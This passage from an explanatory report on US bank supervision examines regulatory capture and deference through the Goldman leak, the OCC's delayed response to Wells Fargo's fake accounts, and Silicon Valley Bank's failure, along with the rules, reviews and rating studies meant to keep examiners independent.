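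Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back to interview the staff again and publish what he found. Dudley said only that he would think about it. He pointed to two reviews that the Board of Governors had announced the day before, one by its own staff and one by its Inspector General. The reviews were to examine whether senior officials received the information they needed about large banks, and whether dissenting views reached them. The Inspector General reported in November 2016 that employees' willingness to share their views varied between Reserve Banks and between teams within the same Reserve Bank, which fits both Hockett's experience and Segarra's.

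### The leak to Goldman's bankers

The day before the hearing, the New York Times reported that a New York Fed employee had passed confidential supervisory information to a former colleague who had gone to work for Goldman. The employee was Jason Gross, and the former colleague was Rohit Bansal, who had been an examiner. According to Senator Brown, Bansal passed the information to executives in Goldman's investment bank to use for their clients' benefit. Those clients included other banks, which would value an adviser who knew what their supervisors thought of them.

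This case shows that secrecy can raise the value of an examiner's contacts. If the information had been public, Goldman would have gained nothing from having a contact at the New York Fed. The case has little to do with deference, because Bansal and Gross broke a rule that everybody at the New York Fed knew, and Goldman could benefit without any examiner softening a finding. Beim thought of supervisors and bankers as a single community whose members all know one another, and saw the leak as a further danger of letting them move so freely between the two sides.

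Dudley told the senators that the New York Fed dismissed anyone who deliberately disclosed such information and referred the case to prosecutors. He said people had gone to jail for it. In November 2015, Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour charge of stealing government property under section 641, before the *Kelly* ruling cast doubt on the section's use in such cases. Neither went to prison. In 2016 a judge sentenced Bansal to two years' probation, 300 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. Goldman, which had dismissed Bansal, paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

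## Wells Fargo and the rules meant to keep examiners independent

Unlike the Goldman examiner, whose superiors fought over a finding she wrote, the OCC's resident examiners at Wells Fargo wrote no finding about the bank's sales practices until April 2015. They knew of hundreds of complaints about those practices by January 2010. Before they wrote it, the Los Angeles Times had reported that employees were opening accounts without customers' permission. The city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, and the OCC issued a public order in September 2016.

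The OCC then had a unit outside the examiners' chain of command review their files. The resulting report, *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), lists missed chances letter by letter. The Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted an observer who could not recall the agency making such an admission after the financial crisis. An audit by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2020), adds the examiners' own explanations.

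### What the examiners knew

Wells Fargo wanted every household to hold eight of its products, about twice as many as customers then had, and called the campaign "Going for Gr-Eight". Employees who fell short could meet their targets by opening accounts that nobody had asked for. Some also moved a customer's money into an unauthorized account to make it look as if the customer had funded it. Colleagues reported such conduct to EthicsLine, the bank's internal hotline. From 2005 the bank's board received regular reports that showed sales violations as the largest category of hotline cases. By early 2010 the OCC's team was receiving the same reports.

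On 13 January 2010 examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, about some 700 hotline cases of gaming. She replied that there were so many because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and dealt with. She added that incentives made up at most 10 to 20 percent of branch employees' cash pay. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that the examiners looked for the cause of the complaints or made the bank do so.

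The table combines the two accounts of what followed.

| Year | What the examiners had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 700 hotline cases of gaming | Questioned Tolstedt; issued a matter requiring attention (MRA) on the handling of complaints |
| 2011 | Gaming still the most common hotline allegation | Cut a 66-day review of pay below executive level to a 20-day review of the bank's own audits of pay; dropped a planned review of the hotline |
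| 2012 | The first of 14 whistleblower cases about sales that the OCC's complaints unit passed on by September 2016 | Reviewed pay policy mainly through interviews with managers, the bank's audits and earlier Federal Reserve work |
| 2013 | A slide presentation on branch incentives; two newspaper articles | Reviewed the incentives only at a "high level"; closed the complaints MRA |
| 2014 | The bank's word that it had fired 30 people; its own risk committee's view that sales conduct was a high and growing risk | Reported no problem with the incentives; scheduled a review of sales practices for the next fiscal year |
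| 2015 | The city's lawsuit; news that 230 employees had lost their jobs or resigned | Issued the first MRA on sales practices in April and five more in June |
| 2016 | Further reports from the bank and its consultants | Declared the practices unsafe or unsound in July; issued the public order in September |

The examiners came closest to identifying the problem in September 2010, when they wrote in an internal assessment that they knew of no analysis of the risks of selling eight products to each household, but didn't ask the bank to do one.

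The MRA on complaints required Wells Fargo to set up a system for collecting complaints from across the bank, but the bank's process left out whistleblowers. The OCC extended the deadline three times. In October 2013 it closed the finding because the bank had met the most significant requirements as originally written, and moved the unfinished work into a broader MRA on risk management. The OCC's reviewers concluded that the problem was still uncorrected in 2016, when the agency included it in the public order. A count of open findings would have improved in 2013 even though the problem remained.

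Examiners had planned to test individual complaints and study how incentives affected selling. They received complaint notes late, had too few staff for such a complex program, and tested neither customers' complaints nor employees' allegations. In an internal memo of November 2013, they admitted that they could not fully assess the branch network's controls. Yet in a January 2014 letter, they told the bank that they had found no features of the incentive program that would encourage "aggressive or egregious sales practices". The letter disclosed that the review was high-level, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance.

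### What reporters and city lawyers found

The Los Angeles Times published its articles in October and December 2013. According to Treasury OIG, the first reported that Wells Fargo had fired about 30 employees in the Los Angeles area. A former employee described forged signatures and accounts opened without customers' knowledge. Another employee said managers made workers who had not opened enough accounts stay late to call friends and relatives. The second article drew on employees' lawsuits over unpaid overtime, some of it worked to meet sales targets.

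The reporters had no right to inspect the bank's books, but they talked to the people under pressure to sell. The examiners directed most of their recorded inquiries to executives. Even in February 2015, the examiner reviewed complaint handling by meeting the branch network's managers and asking them clarifying questions. The resulting letter called oversight of complaints satisfactory while another MRA on complaints was still open.

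The examiners met the bank's managers in January 2014 to discuss the December article. The managers told them about the 30 dismissals, which the examiners considered trivial in a workforce of about 200,000. But the hotline report that an examiner had read in December 2009 should have made them doubt that figure, because it listed 180 dismissals and resignations over gaming in the first nine months of 2009. If reporters had seen the larger figure, they could have asked whether the trouble in Los Angeles was part of a much larger problem.

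Publicity got the OCC to act, but slowly. The articles led it to add sales practices to its plan for the fiscal year that began in October 2014, and it issued the first MRA a month before the lawsuit. The lawsuit got a faster response. Examiners told Treasury OIG that they immediately began a bank-wide review, and they issued five MRAs within eight weeks. In these they criticized the tone set by the bank's leaders, its oversight of sales, complaint handling, branch controls, and internal auditors. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $50 million to the city and county, and $35 million to the OCC. Testifying to the Senate as Comptroller of the Currency, Curry (2016) called the bank's conduct "reckless" and thanked the Los Angeles City Attorney for his cooperation.

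### Testing the four explanations

The examiners did not see how large the problem was, and the bank helped keep it from them. In a 2020 agreement with the Justice Department, Wells Fargo admitted that leaders of its branch network had played down the sales pressure and the extent of the misconduct during the OCC's February and May 2015 examinations. Also in 2020, the OCC alleged in charges against former executives that even the figure of 230 departures was misleading, because the branch network dismissed 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for such misconduct. But Wells Fargo's admission covers only 2015. In the five years before that, the examiners could have measured the problem by testing a sample of complaints, but they repeatedly planned such tests and did not carry them out.

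They also had reasons to wait. They told Treasury OIG that banks don't fail because of deposit accounts, and that two large enforcement orders, one on money laundering and one on mortgages, had taken up their staff's time. The team planned its work 6 to 18 months ahead and needed senior approval to change the plan. These constraints were serious in 2010 and 2011 but are a weaker excuse for 2014, since examiners were supposed to follow the OCC's handbook by updating plans as risks changed and testing some transactions even in areas they considered safe.

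The fake accounts hurt customers long before they threatened the bank's finances, so similar sales practices could still get low priority. Under the new rule on MRAs, an examiner who had only the 2010 hotline reports might have struggled to show either a violation of law or foreseeable harm to the bank's financial condition.

Lack of support explains some of the gaps. Senior managers approved the cut to the 2011 review of pay, and the examiner-in-charge canceled other examinations to staff the two enforcement orders. But neither inquiry describes a superior blocking an examiner from issuing a finding on sales practices.

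Neither inquiry reports a finding that was softened after the bank objected, but the records would not reliably show one. Eight of the 14 whistleblower cases had no documents in the examiners' filing system, and the reviewers could not find the sample of 14 hotline cases on which the team had based a favorable conclusion in 2010. Examiners did say that the bank's solid reputation gave them confidence in its answers, which had sounded "reasonable and unrehearsed". This deference to the people they would have had to check was the main reason they did not know how bad the problem was, and it explains the failure better than any favor or threat from the bank would.

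### Rotation and the one-year rule

US agencies have several rules meant to stop examiners from growing too close to a bank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed these rules in two reports, *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) on the Federal Reserve and *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) on the OCC.

The simplest rule is rotation. A bank has less to gain from winning over an examiner who will soon leave, and the successor has no earlier judgments to defend. The OCC moves the examiner-in-charge of a large bank to another bank every five years. Leaders of smaller examiner teams within a bank must change positions every ten years, but they can take another post at the same bank and stay for ten more years. According to GAO, the policy covered only managers, who made up about 23 percent of the staff in the OCC's large-bank division in 2018. The others belonged to a union, and the OCC had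 not extended rotation to them.

When examiners rotate, knowledge of the bank is lost. A newcomer has to learn how the bank makes its money, which of its reports are reliable and which promises it has broken, and until then depends on the files and the bank's managers. Wells Fargo's files would have served a newcomer badly, because the OCC's own reviewers had trouble tracing what had happened to old findings. An examiner who arrived in late 2013 would have found the MRA about complaints marked closed. When records are poor, rotation can temporarily increase examiners' reliance on the bank, which it is meant to reduce.

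GAO still considers rotation worthwhile despite that drawback. It audited the FDIC in *Bank Supervision* (2020), returned to the subject in November 2024, and then pressed the agency to adopt rotation requirements too. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, GAO argued that the requirements would help ensure that decisions to take stronger action against a bank are independent and based on evidence.

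A second rule restricts where examiners can work after leaving government. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank for two or more of their last 12 months in government may not take pay from that bank or its holding company, as an employee or consultant, for a year after leaving. The delay is meant to make a job offer less valuable as a reward for leniency. Other members of the examination team can join the bank immediately. A separate rule bars highly paid officials for a year from lobbying the OCC on behalf of a new employer, but lets them work for a bank immediately.

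For examiners who can leave at once, the OCC relies on a review of their past work. When one accepts a job at a bank he or she recently examined, a colleague from another bank's team checks the examiner's papers for signs of favoritism. From 2015 through 2017, 86 departing employees reported that they were going to a bank, thrift or holding company, and 59 of them had learned of the job through personal connections or because the bank approached them. GAO found that the OCC had done 16 reviews and had skipped a review in three other cases, although those employees had worked on matters involving the new employer within the past year. One review noted a possible ethics violation, and the OCC referred the employee to the inspector general.

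The design of the check matters more than the three omissions. A reviewer can judge only what is in the papers, and an examiner who was lenient by not asking a question will have left little there. Longer bans would reduce the temptation further, but GAO warns that career restrictions shrink the agency's pool of talent. The Federal Reserve was less able to judge the problem because in 2017 it did not systematically collect data on where its examiners came from and where they went. Later studies of ratings provide some evidence on whether the revolving door makes examiners lenient at all.

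### Moving examiners out of the bank

In 2013 the OCC asked an international team to review how it supervised large and midsize banks. According to GAO, the team's December 2013 report warned that examiners could "get stale and become too familiar with the mid-management of the institution". It recommended moving examiners from the banks' buildings into shared OCC offices where practical. It also questioned why the OCC's vision statement included helping national banks "to compete effectively", and the agency rewrote the statement.

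Moving examiners out of a bank's offices is supposed to keep them independent by changing whom they see every day. In a shared office, they eat lunch with examiners assigned to other banks and can ask whether 700 complaints about gaming is a normal number. The reviewers expected the move to improve information sharing between teams and the appearance of independence. But examiners would travel more and have fewer of the casual conversations in which they learn that a manager is leaving or a project is in trouble.

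The OCC began the move, but in 2017 a new Comptroller, Joseph Otting, canceled it as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. He may have been right about the practical difficulties, but the OCC's own risk committee did not formally analyze how the reversal would affect the risk of capture. The agency said that rotating examiners and using experts who worked across several banks would protect its independence. Because the OCC never completed the move, there is no good evidence of whether distance makes examiners stricter.

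### Comparing banks and deciding in Washington

In a "horizontal" examination, one team asks the same questions at several banks, so examiners can spot an unusual bank and test explanations that sound reasonable in isolation. If other banks with healthy reporting cultures had received far fewer complaints about gaming, Tolstedt's answer would have been hard to believe. When the OCC later compared sales practices across large banks, it first had to write detailed instructions for examiners. Its reviewers thought such instructions might have helped the Wells Fargo team identify the problem earlier.

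Comparing banks takes time, though. The OCC included Wells Fargo in a horizontal review of unfair and deceptive practices in November 2011, but it waited for related work at the bank to finish and did not send the bank a letter with its conclusions until January 2014. The letter included a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) because the bank had a high risk of treating customers unfairly and no effective program for controlling that risk. The review was also supposed to look for patterns in complaints, but the letter included no conclusions about them. A standard set of questions can also miss a danger specific to one bank, which a resident examiner is better placed to notice.

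The Federal Reserve has gone further than the OCC in taking decisions away from the teams at individual banks. In 2010 it put the largest financial companies into a common program run by the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee. By late 2017 the program covered 13 companies, nine of which the New York Fed supervised. New York Fed staff still did the daily work at those nine, but they could only recommend a company's annual rating. One committee compared the staff's findings and recommended ratings across companies. Then an operating committee of officials from the Board of Governors and the Reserve Banks, chaired by a senior Board official, approved each rating.

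This arrangement moved the final decision from New York to a committee led from Washington, whose members a single bank would find harder to win over. However, those officials know the bank mainly from what the team tells them. Although they can correct a rating that looks too generous compared with the others, they cannot easily notice a problem the team never reported. Central review would probably have done little about the hotline complaints at Wells Fargo unless somebody had asked for the figures.

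GAO concluded that the program made decisions more transparent and accountable, but found gaps in its guidance and in how the Board monitored the four Reserve Banks that took part. The Board had not finished its own system for identifying risks such as capture. GAO made six recommendations. According to the 2017 report, the Federal Reserve neither accepted nor rejected them, but described work under way to address them. American Banker reported that the Federal Reserve also maintained it was already managing the risk of capture effectively.

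### Dissent and the missing drafts

An examiner who loses an argument with the examiner-in-charge at the OCC can appeal to the agency's Ombudsman, who is independent of the supervision staff and reports to the Comptroller. The Ombudsman can investigate, and OCC guidance forbids retaliation. But the examiner cannot remain anonymous, so anyone who appeals must rely on that guidance for protection. At the Federal Reserve, Reserve Bank staff have ways to take their views directly to Board officials. One Reserve Bank also has a scribe attend meetings on draft findings to record changes and disagreements. A scribe might have recorded the kind of dispute over which Carmen Segarra lost her job at the New York Fed.

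Appeals slow decisions and can strain relations within a team. They also help only when someone disagrees. Neither inquiry into Wells Fargo mentions an examiner who pushed for a finding on sales practices and was overruled.

GAO's most damaging criticism was that the OCC's rules destroyed evidence of disagreement by requiring teams to delete drafts of their conclusions and of their letters to banks. In one examination, the file names showed that the final letter was the ninth draft, and the first eight were gone. In two of the three examinations whose papers GAO studied, examiners had proposed MRAs that never reached the bank, and the papers did not show how the team had decided to drop them. In one of these two, the papers recorded that the bank had begun to address the issue and that another regulator planned to look at it. Either could be a good reason, but nobody could tell from the papers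 whether it was the actual one.

The files also contained no minutes of meetings with the banks. Of the 69 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said their teams met bank officials to discuss findings before the formal closing meeting. Six said what they heard in these meetings could change the findings. Some bankers bypassed the examiners and went to senior OCC officials, and six employees said certain officials handled these approaches themselves and might not tell the team.

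None of this proves that the banks had captured anyone. GAO chose too few examinations to generalize from, and it was auditing the safeguards, not judging whether particular findings were too lenient. But it established that a later investigator would have had difficulty telling whether regulators had changed their minds for good reason or given in to the bank.

The OCC rejected five of GAO's nine recommendations. It argued that recording deliberations and conversations would take time away from examining banks, that old drafts served little purpose, and that several layers of review already controlled the risk of capture. The first objection has some force because the examiners at Wells Fargo were short of time. The last is weaker because, without the drafts, nobody can check whether review strengthened or softened a finding.

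By October 2022 the agency had changed its practice on the most important point by revising the form on which large-bank examiners record their conclusions. The revised form requires them to explain why a proposed MRA did not reach the final letter. GAO accepted this as satisfying its recommendations on deliberations, drafts and contacts with banks. The change is an improvement, but the explanation is weaker evidence than the drafts would be, because the people who dropped a finding may also write the explanation for dropping it. Examiners also have nothing to explain if they never propose an MRA, as happened with sales practices at Wells Fargo before 2015.

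By June 2026, GAO considered seven of its nine recommendations to the OCC carried out. The OCC still did not track examiners' informal suggestions to banks, even though some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding MRAs and so have a reason to prefer suggestions. It also had no policy of checking for conflicts of interest when assigning examiners to a bank. It relied on employees to report conflicts, whereas the Federal Reserve's scheduling software checks for them automatically. By October 2024, the OCC's project to add conflict information to its staffing process was behind schedule.

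The OCC more readily accepted its own reviewers' advice. Their nine recommendations after Wells Fargo included periodic analysis of complaints and whistleblower cases at large banks and an agency-wide process for handling whistleblowers. In January 2018 senators accused the agency of failing to carry out the recommendations, which the OCC called "completely inaccurate", according to Banking Exchange's *OCC fires back at Senate critics*. The OCC told the Treasury's inspector general that it had finished all nine by June 2018, which suggests that some work remained when the senators wrote. The inspector general checked the supporting documents only for the recommendations on complaint analysis and whistleblower handling.

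## Silicon Valley Bank: problems found but not fixed in time

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had 31 open supervisory findings when California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had. SVB failed despite these findings, whereas Wells Fargo's examiners had for years written no finding about its sales practices. According to GAO, the FDIC first estimated that SVB's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion.

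SVB held a California charter and belonged to the Federal Reserve System, so the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it alongside the state. Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct. It also released several years of SVB's examination reports, ratings and supervisory letters, all of which are normally confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review justifies the release on the grounds that the events were exceptional. The bank had already failed, so releasing the documents could no longer start a run on it.

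Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered and oversaw the review. Staff who had not supervised SVB wrote it. They warned that they had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer inquiry might reach different conclusions.

### Long-dated bonds and deposits that could leave

SVB served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds behind them. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited the money they raised, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41 percent at other large banks. SVB put much of the money into government-backed mortgage bonds, which were very unlikely to default but would not mature for ten years or more.

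A hypothetical bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of its owners' money. Half of the assets are bonds that pay 1.5 percent a year. For each percentage point that interest rates rise, these bonds lose about 6 percent of their market value, roughly as much as SVB's largest group of bonds did. If rates rise by 3 points, the bonds lose about 18 percent of their value, or $9 million, which is more than the owners' $8 million.

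If depositors stay, the bank can wait for the bonds to mature and get all its money back. Accounting rules let it keep reporting the bonds at roughly what it paid, as long as it intends and is able to hold them to maturity. If depositors leave, it has to sell the bonds and take the loss. It could try to keep depositors by raising the interest on deposits to 3 percent, but it would then lose $750,000 a year because the bonds earn half that rate. Uninsured depositors who work this out may rush to withdraw their money.

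SVB's managers watched projected income for the coming year, which suggested that the bank would gain from rising interest rates. A second measure, which estimates how rates change the value of everything a bank owns and owes, had exceeded SVB's own limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the managers brought it back within the limits by changing the model to assume that deposits would stay longer, without reducing the actual risk. Between March and July they also removed the hedges that protected the bank's income against rising rates.

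### From May 2021 to March 2023

The Federal Reserve supervised banks with less than $100 billion in assets lightly and assigned larger teams to bigger banks. SVB passed $100 billion in 2021. The bank had a CAMELS rating, and its holding company had a separate rating, which was given in words from 2022. The timeline combines dates from several chapters of the review. An MRA is a "matter requiring attention", and an MRIA, a "matter requiring immediate attention", is more urgent.

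| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB moves into the group of banks that get large-bank supervision |
| 3 May 2021 | The bank gets a composite rating of 2, with 1 for liquidity and 2 for everything else, as in every year since 2017 |
| 9 July 2021 | The holding company gets a 2 in every category |
| 2 November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity, two of them MRIAs |
| November 2021 | Supervisors consider rating governance deficient and decide to wait |
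| 31 May 2022 | They issue three MRIAs, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| 17 August 2022 | The bank's composite and management ratings fall to 3 and liquidity to 2; capital, asset quality, earnings and market risk stay at 2. The holding company gets "deficient" for governance and satisfactory grades for capital and liquidity |
| 1 November 2022 | Supervisors plan to lower the bank's market-risk rating from 2 to 3 |
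| 15 November 2022 | They issue an MRA because SVB's interest-rate forecasts are unreliable |
| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB expects to lose over $100 billion more that day, and California closes it |

The planned downgrade for market risk never reached the bank, and neither did a memorandum of understanding meant to make SVB's board fix the problems. In the August letter, which the Federal Reserve released with the review, supervisors told SVB to expect this agreement "shortly", but it was still a draft nearly seven months later.

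Of the 31 open findings, 12 were MRIAs. Six of the 31 concerned liquidity, one concerned interest rate modeling, and 13 appear from their titles to concern computer systems, data or information security.

### What the examiners identified and what they missed

Examiners began criticizing SVB's risk management in 2018 but rated its management 2 until 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* attributes the rating to the bank's good profits and the fact that its weaknesses had not yet caused losses. The Office of Thrift Supervision had reasoned similarly about Washington Mutual. The larger team that took over in 2021 recognized SVB's weak governance within months.

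Supervision of SVB's liquidity improved markedly when the team changed. Previously, a single examiner might cover liquidity, interest rates and investments in two or three weeks. Examiners relied on a standard ratio that counted SVB's huge uninsured accounts as a stable source of money. The new team's first liquidity examination found basic faults under standards that applied to banks of any size. SVB's stress test was too mild, and the bank had not properly tested its emergency sources of cash. The second criticism proved accurate 16 months later, in March 2023, when SVB had little collateral at the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks that need cash, and could not move its bonds there quickly.

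The new team of supervisors criticized how SVB managed liquidity but did not conclude that it was short of cash. From July 2022 the law required SVB to hold enough readily salable assets to survive 30 days of its own stress test. By the end of August, it was about $18 billion short. SVB called this an "operational" shortfall, meaning that it owned enough bonds but had not arranged to turn them into cash fast enough, and the supervisors adopted the term. The reviewers thought the shortfall was an apparent breach of the rule and should have led to an MRIA. In October SVB changed the test's assumptions, which reduced the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew about the change and planned to look into it in 2023.

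Supervisors were most lenient on interest-rate risk. They saw that SVB was exceeding its limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but raised the related weaknesses only as written advisories or spoken observations, not as findings. In 2022 the team put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to concentrate on governance and liquidity. It issued the November finding after SVB reported that its income was about to fall. Supervisors gave less attention to areas with good ratings, so the rating of 2 had made them less likely to find a reason to change it.

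### Why the supervisors were slow

The reviewers blamed a culture of consensus in which supervisors kept seeking more evidence. In November 2021 the new team thought it might have grounds to rate governance deficient. Officials in San Francisco and Washington decided that this rating did not yet have enough support, partly because the previous team had given SVB a 2 only a few months earlier. Officials in Washington then let the rating slip six months, to August 2022. The memorandum of understanding needed input from supervisors and lawyers at both levels of the Federal Reserve and from the state, and they delayed it further to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

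The same Washington staff who took part in rating banks also graded how well San Francisco supervised them. The Federal Reserve reviewers thought this might lead San Francisco to defer to Washington. From 2019 on, Washington always gave San Francisco's programs for regional and large banks one of the top two grades, and in 2022 it praised the SVB team's "superior ability".

Barr's review also blames a change of policy after 2018, under his predecessor, Randal Quarles. It makes two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that weaker rules delayed closer supervision. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years. The new team found serious faults in its first liquidity examination, so it would probably have found them sooner if it had started sooner.

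The other claim is that pressure from the top made supervisors less assertive. Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that they felt they had to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, supervisors told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. But the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* concedes that no formal policy required this change in approach and that it is hard to judge how much the change mattered at SVB. Quarles left the post in October 2021, and Barr took over in July 2022. Most of the delay in drafting the final agreement therefore came under Barr, whose own staff did the review.

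The Federal Reserve's inspector general was in a better position to judge both men. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks. According to Banking Dive, the inspector general noted "multiple instances" in which supervisors should have acted earlier or more firmly. Davis Polk, a law firm that represents large banks, points out that the review criticizes staff more than Barr's report does. The review blames the looser rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and it does not blame Quarles for a less assertive culture. That supports Barr's first claim and leaves staff interviews as the main evidence for his second. The staff's account may be true, but supervisors of a bank that has just failed also have a reason to say that their superiors held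 them back.

A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) rejected Barr's diagnosis. He argued that SVB's supervisors were "plenty assertive", but about compliance processes rather than the risks that destroyed the bank. The findings partly support him, since far more of them concerned technology than interest rates. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr, went further in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings issued to SVB since 2019 had addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*.

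Taken literally, Bowman's claim is wrong, because six of the findings were about liquidity, including one that criticized the emergency funding plan that failed in March 2023. The claim is right in a narrower sense, because the findings on liquidity and interest rates required better tests, limits, plans and models, but none directly told SVB to hold more cash or reduce its exposure to rising rates.

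Some of the slowness had ordinary causes. Supervisors spent over 40 percent fewer scheduled hours on SVB in 2020 than in 2017, partly because of the pandemic. In June 2021, Washington approved a team of 20 for the bank, which had grown, but only 15 were in place 18 months later. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often unclear, and it recommended more specific ones. It also thought the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable governance standards may have delayed stronger action. The 1991 law forces supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls too low, but SVB's reported capital ratio was higher than the average for other large banks. GAO had recommended other triggers in 2011, which the agencies considered but did not adopt, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023).

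Deference to SVB itself is the explanation with the least evidence. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board of directors, as The Hill's *Regulators to blame in part for SVB, Signature Bank failures* points out, but neither Barr's reviewers nor GAO traced any decision to this, and the reviewers found no unethical behavior. Two decisions resemble deference. Supervisors accepted SVB's description of its cash shortfall as operational, and they declined to cite the bank for having no chief risk officer for most of 2022 because it was looking for one. Waiting for SVB to fill the post was arguably reasonable, since supervisors had themselves concluded that the previous officer lacked the necessary experience. Accepting its account of the shortfall is harder to excuse, but they might have made the same mistake about a bank they disliked.

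### The second review

In 2026 Bowman commissioned an outside review from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's earlier review as an internal exercise with a short timetable and limited scope. Bowman had a stake in the findings because, as a governor, she had voted for the 2019 rules that Barr's review criticized. A February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) raised the concern that she wanted to shift the blame. In June senators added that Starling appeared to have close connections to Quarles, and in July another letter asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to examine the contract.

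Bowman announced the first findings on 18 September, before releasing the full report. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed the delay in acting partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who could make decisions. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history".

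The two reviews conflict less than they appear to in the political argument. Barr's reviewers described pressure that staff felt even without a formal policy, so the absence of a directive does not refute them. Both reviews found that supervisors wanted too much certainty and did not know who had the final say. David Beim had heard similar complaints at the New York Fed in 2009. These problems therefore predated the 2018 policy and were not limited to San Francisco, although the policy may have made them worse.

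In the newspaper column *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف*, the economist Amit Seru explains why such a habit would last. An examiner who acts and is wrong can expect criticism from the bank and from politicians. If the examiner waits, the problem may disappear, or surface so much later that nobody can be held responsible. Bowman has introduced monthly reports that let examiners take concerns directly to senior supervisors, but Seru thinks her reforms do not change these incentives. He proposes using software to flag a bank's worsening risks, so that an examiner who waits has to explain why, and protecting examiners who make reasonable decisions that turn out to be mistaken.

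This account fits the records best. It doesn't assume that supervisors favored the bank, and it explains why they could issue dozens of findings and still hesitate over a downgrade. Supervisors issue an MRA to get a bank to improve something, but a downgrade also implies that their colleagues' previous rating was wrong.

### Whether publication would have helped

Much of the danger was visible without the confidential supervisory documents. SVB disclosed the unrealized losses on its bonds in its accounts, and its call report showed how few of its deposits were insured. Short sellers increased their bets against its shares from April 2022, but on 1 March 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts covering the shares still rated them "buy" or "hold", and the credit rating agencies had kept their ratings stable for years. Public disclosure did not lead SVB to reduce its risks in time.

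Depositors ran on SVB the day after it announced its loss and its need for capital. Barr's reviewers thought social media had fueled the run. A later analysis by Charles River Associates, another consulting firm, found no evidence of this, and 96 percent of the social media discussion came after the failure had become inevitable, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*.

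We can only guess how investors and depositors would have responded to the supervisors' findings, because they never saw them while the bank was open. The effect would probably have depended on the date. Publishing the ratings in May 2021 would have done harm, since depositors would have read that SVB's liquidity was excellent. November 2021 would have been a much better time, because interest rates were low, the bonds had not yet lost much value, and SVB's share price peaked that month. Investors who read the six liquidity findings might have pressed the bank to hold more cash. The bank could have raised capital on good terms, and depositors would have had little reason to run.

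By August 2022 interest rates had risen, and a published composite rating of 3 might have started the run seven months early. The slow withdrawals that followed public enforcement orders after 1989 are a poor guide to how SVB's depositors would have reacted, because probably few of those banks depended as heavily on uninsured deposits. No one knows whether an earlier run would have cost the insurance fund more or less than $20 billion.

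The effect on supervisors is just as uncertain. If reporters had known about the November 2021 findings, they could have asked every month what the Federal Reserve was doing about them, and officials might have finished the agreement sooner. But these officials already wanted near certainty before downgrading a bank in private, and they could have waited even longer if they knew a public downgrade might start a run.

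## Federal and state examiners rating the same banks

Investigators opened the files on Washington Mutual, Wells Fargo and SVB because each bank had failed or caused a scandal. Nobody opens the files on banks that recovered after examiners treated them just as patiently. Suppose examiners found the same weakness at 100 banks and gave them all more time, and 95 fixed it while five failed. Investigators looking into the five failures would find that examiners saw the problem and waited. They might call this capture, even though the lenient rating was correct for the other 95 banks. Single cases therefore can't establish how common deference is, although they can show how an examiner comes to defer.

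Measuring leniency requires two examiners with different ties to judge the same bank. US law provides for this at most state-chartered banks, where state and federal examiners take turns. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses confidential ratings from a Federal Reserve database to compare the two.

### Taking turns

Because banks can choose their supervisors, a simple comparison of two agencies' ratings can't show which agency is more lenient. The agency with the better ratings may supervise better banks.

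Alternating examinations avoid this problem. The Riegle Act of 1994 let state and federal agencies accept each other's examinations, so that banks would not face both in one year. The state examines a bank, and the Federal Reserve or the FDIC examines it 12 or 18 months later. Neither the bank nor the agencies choose the next examiner based on the bank's condition.

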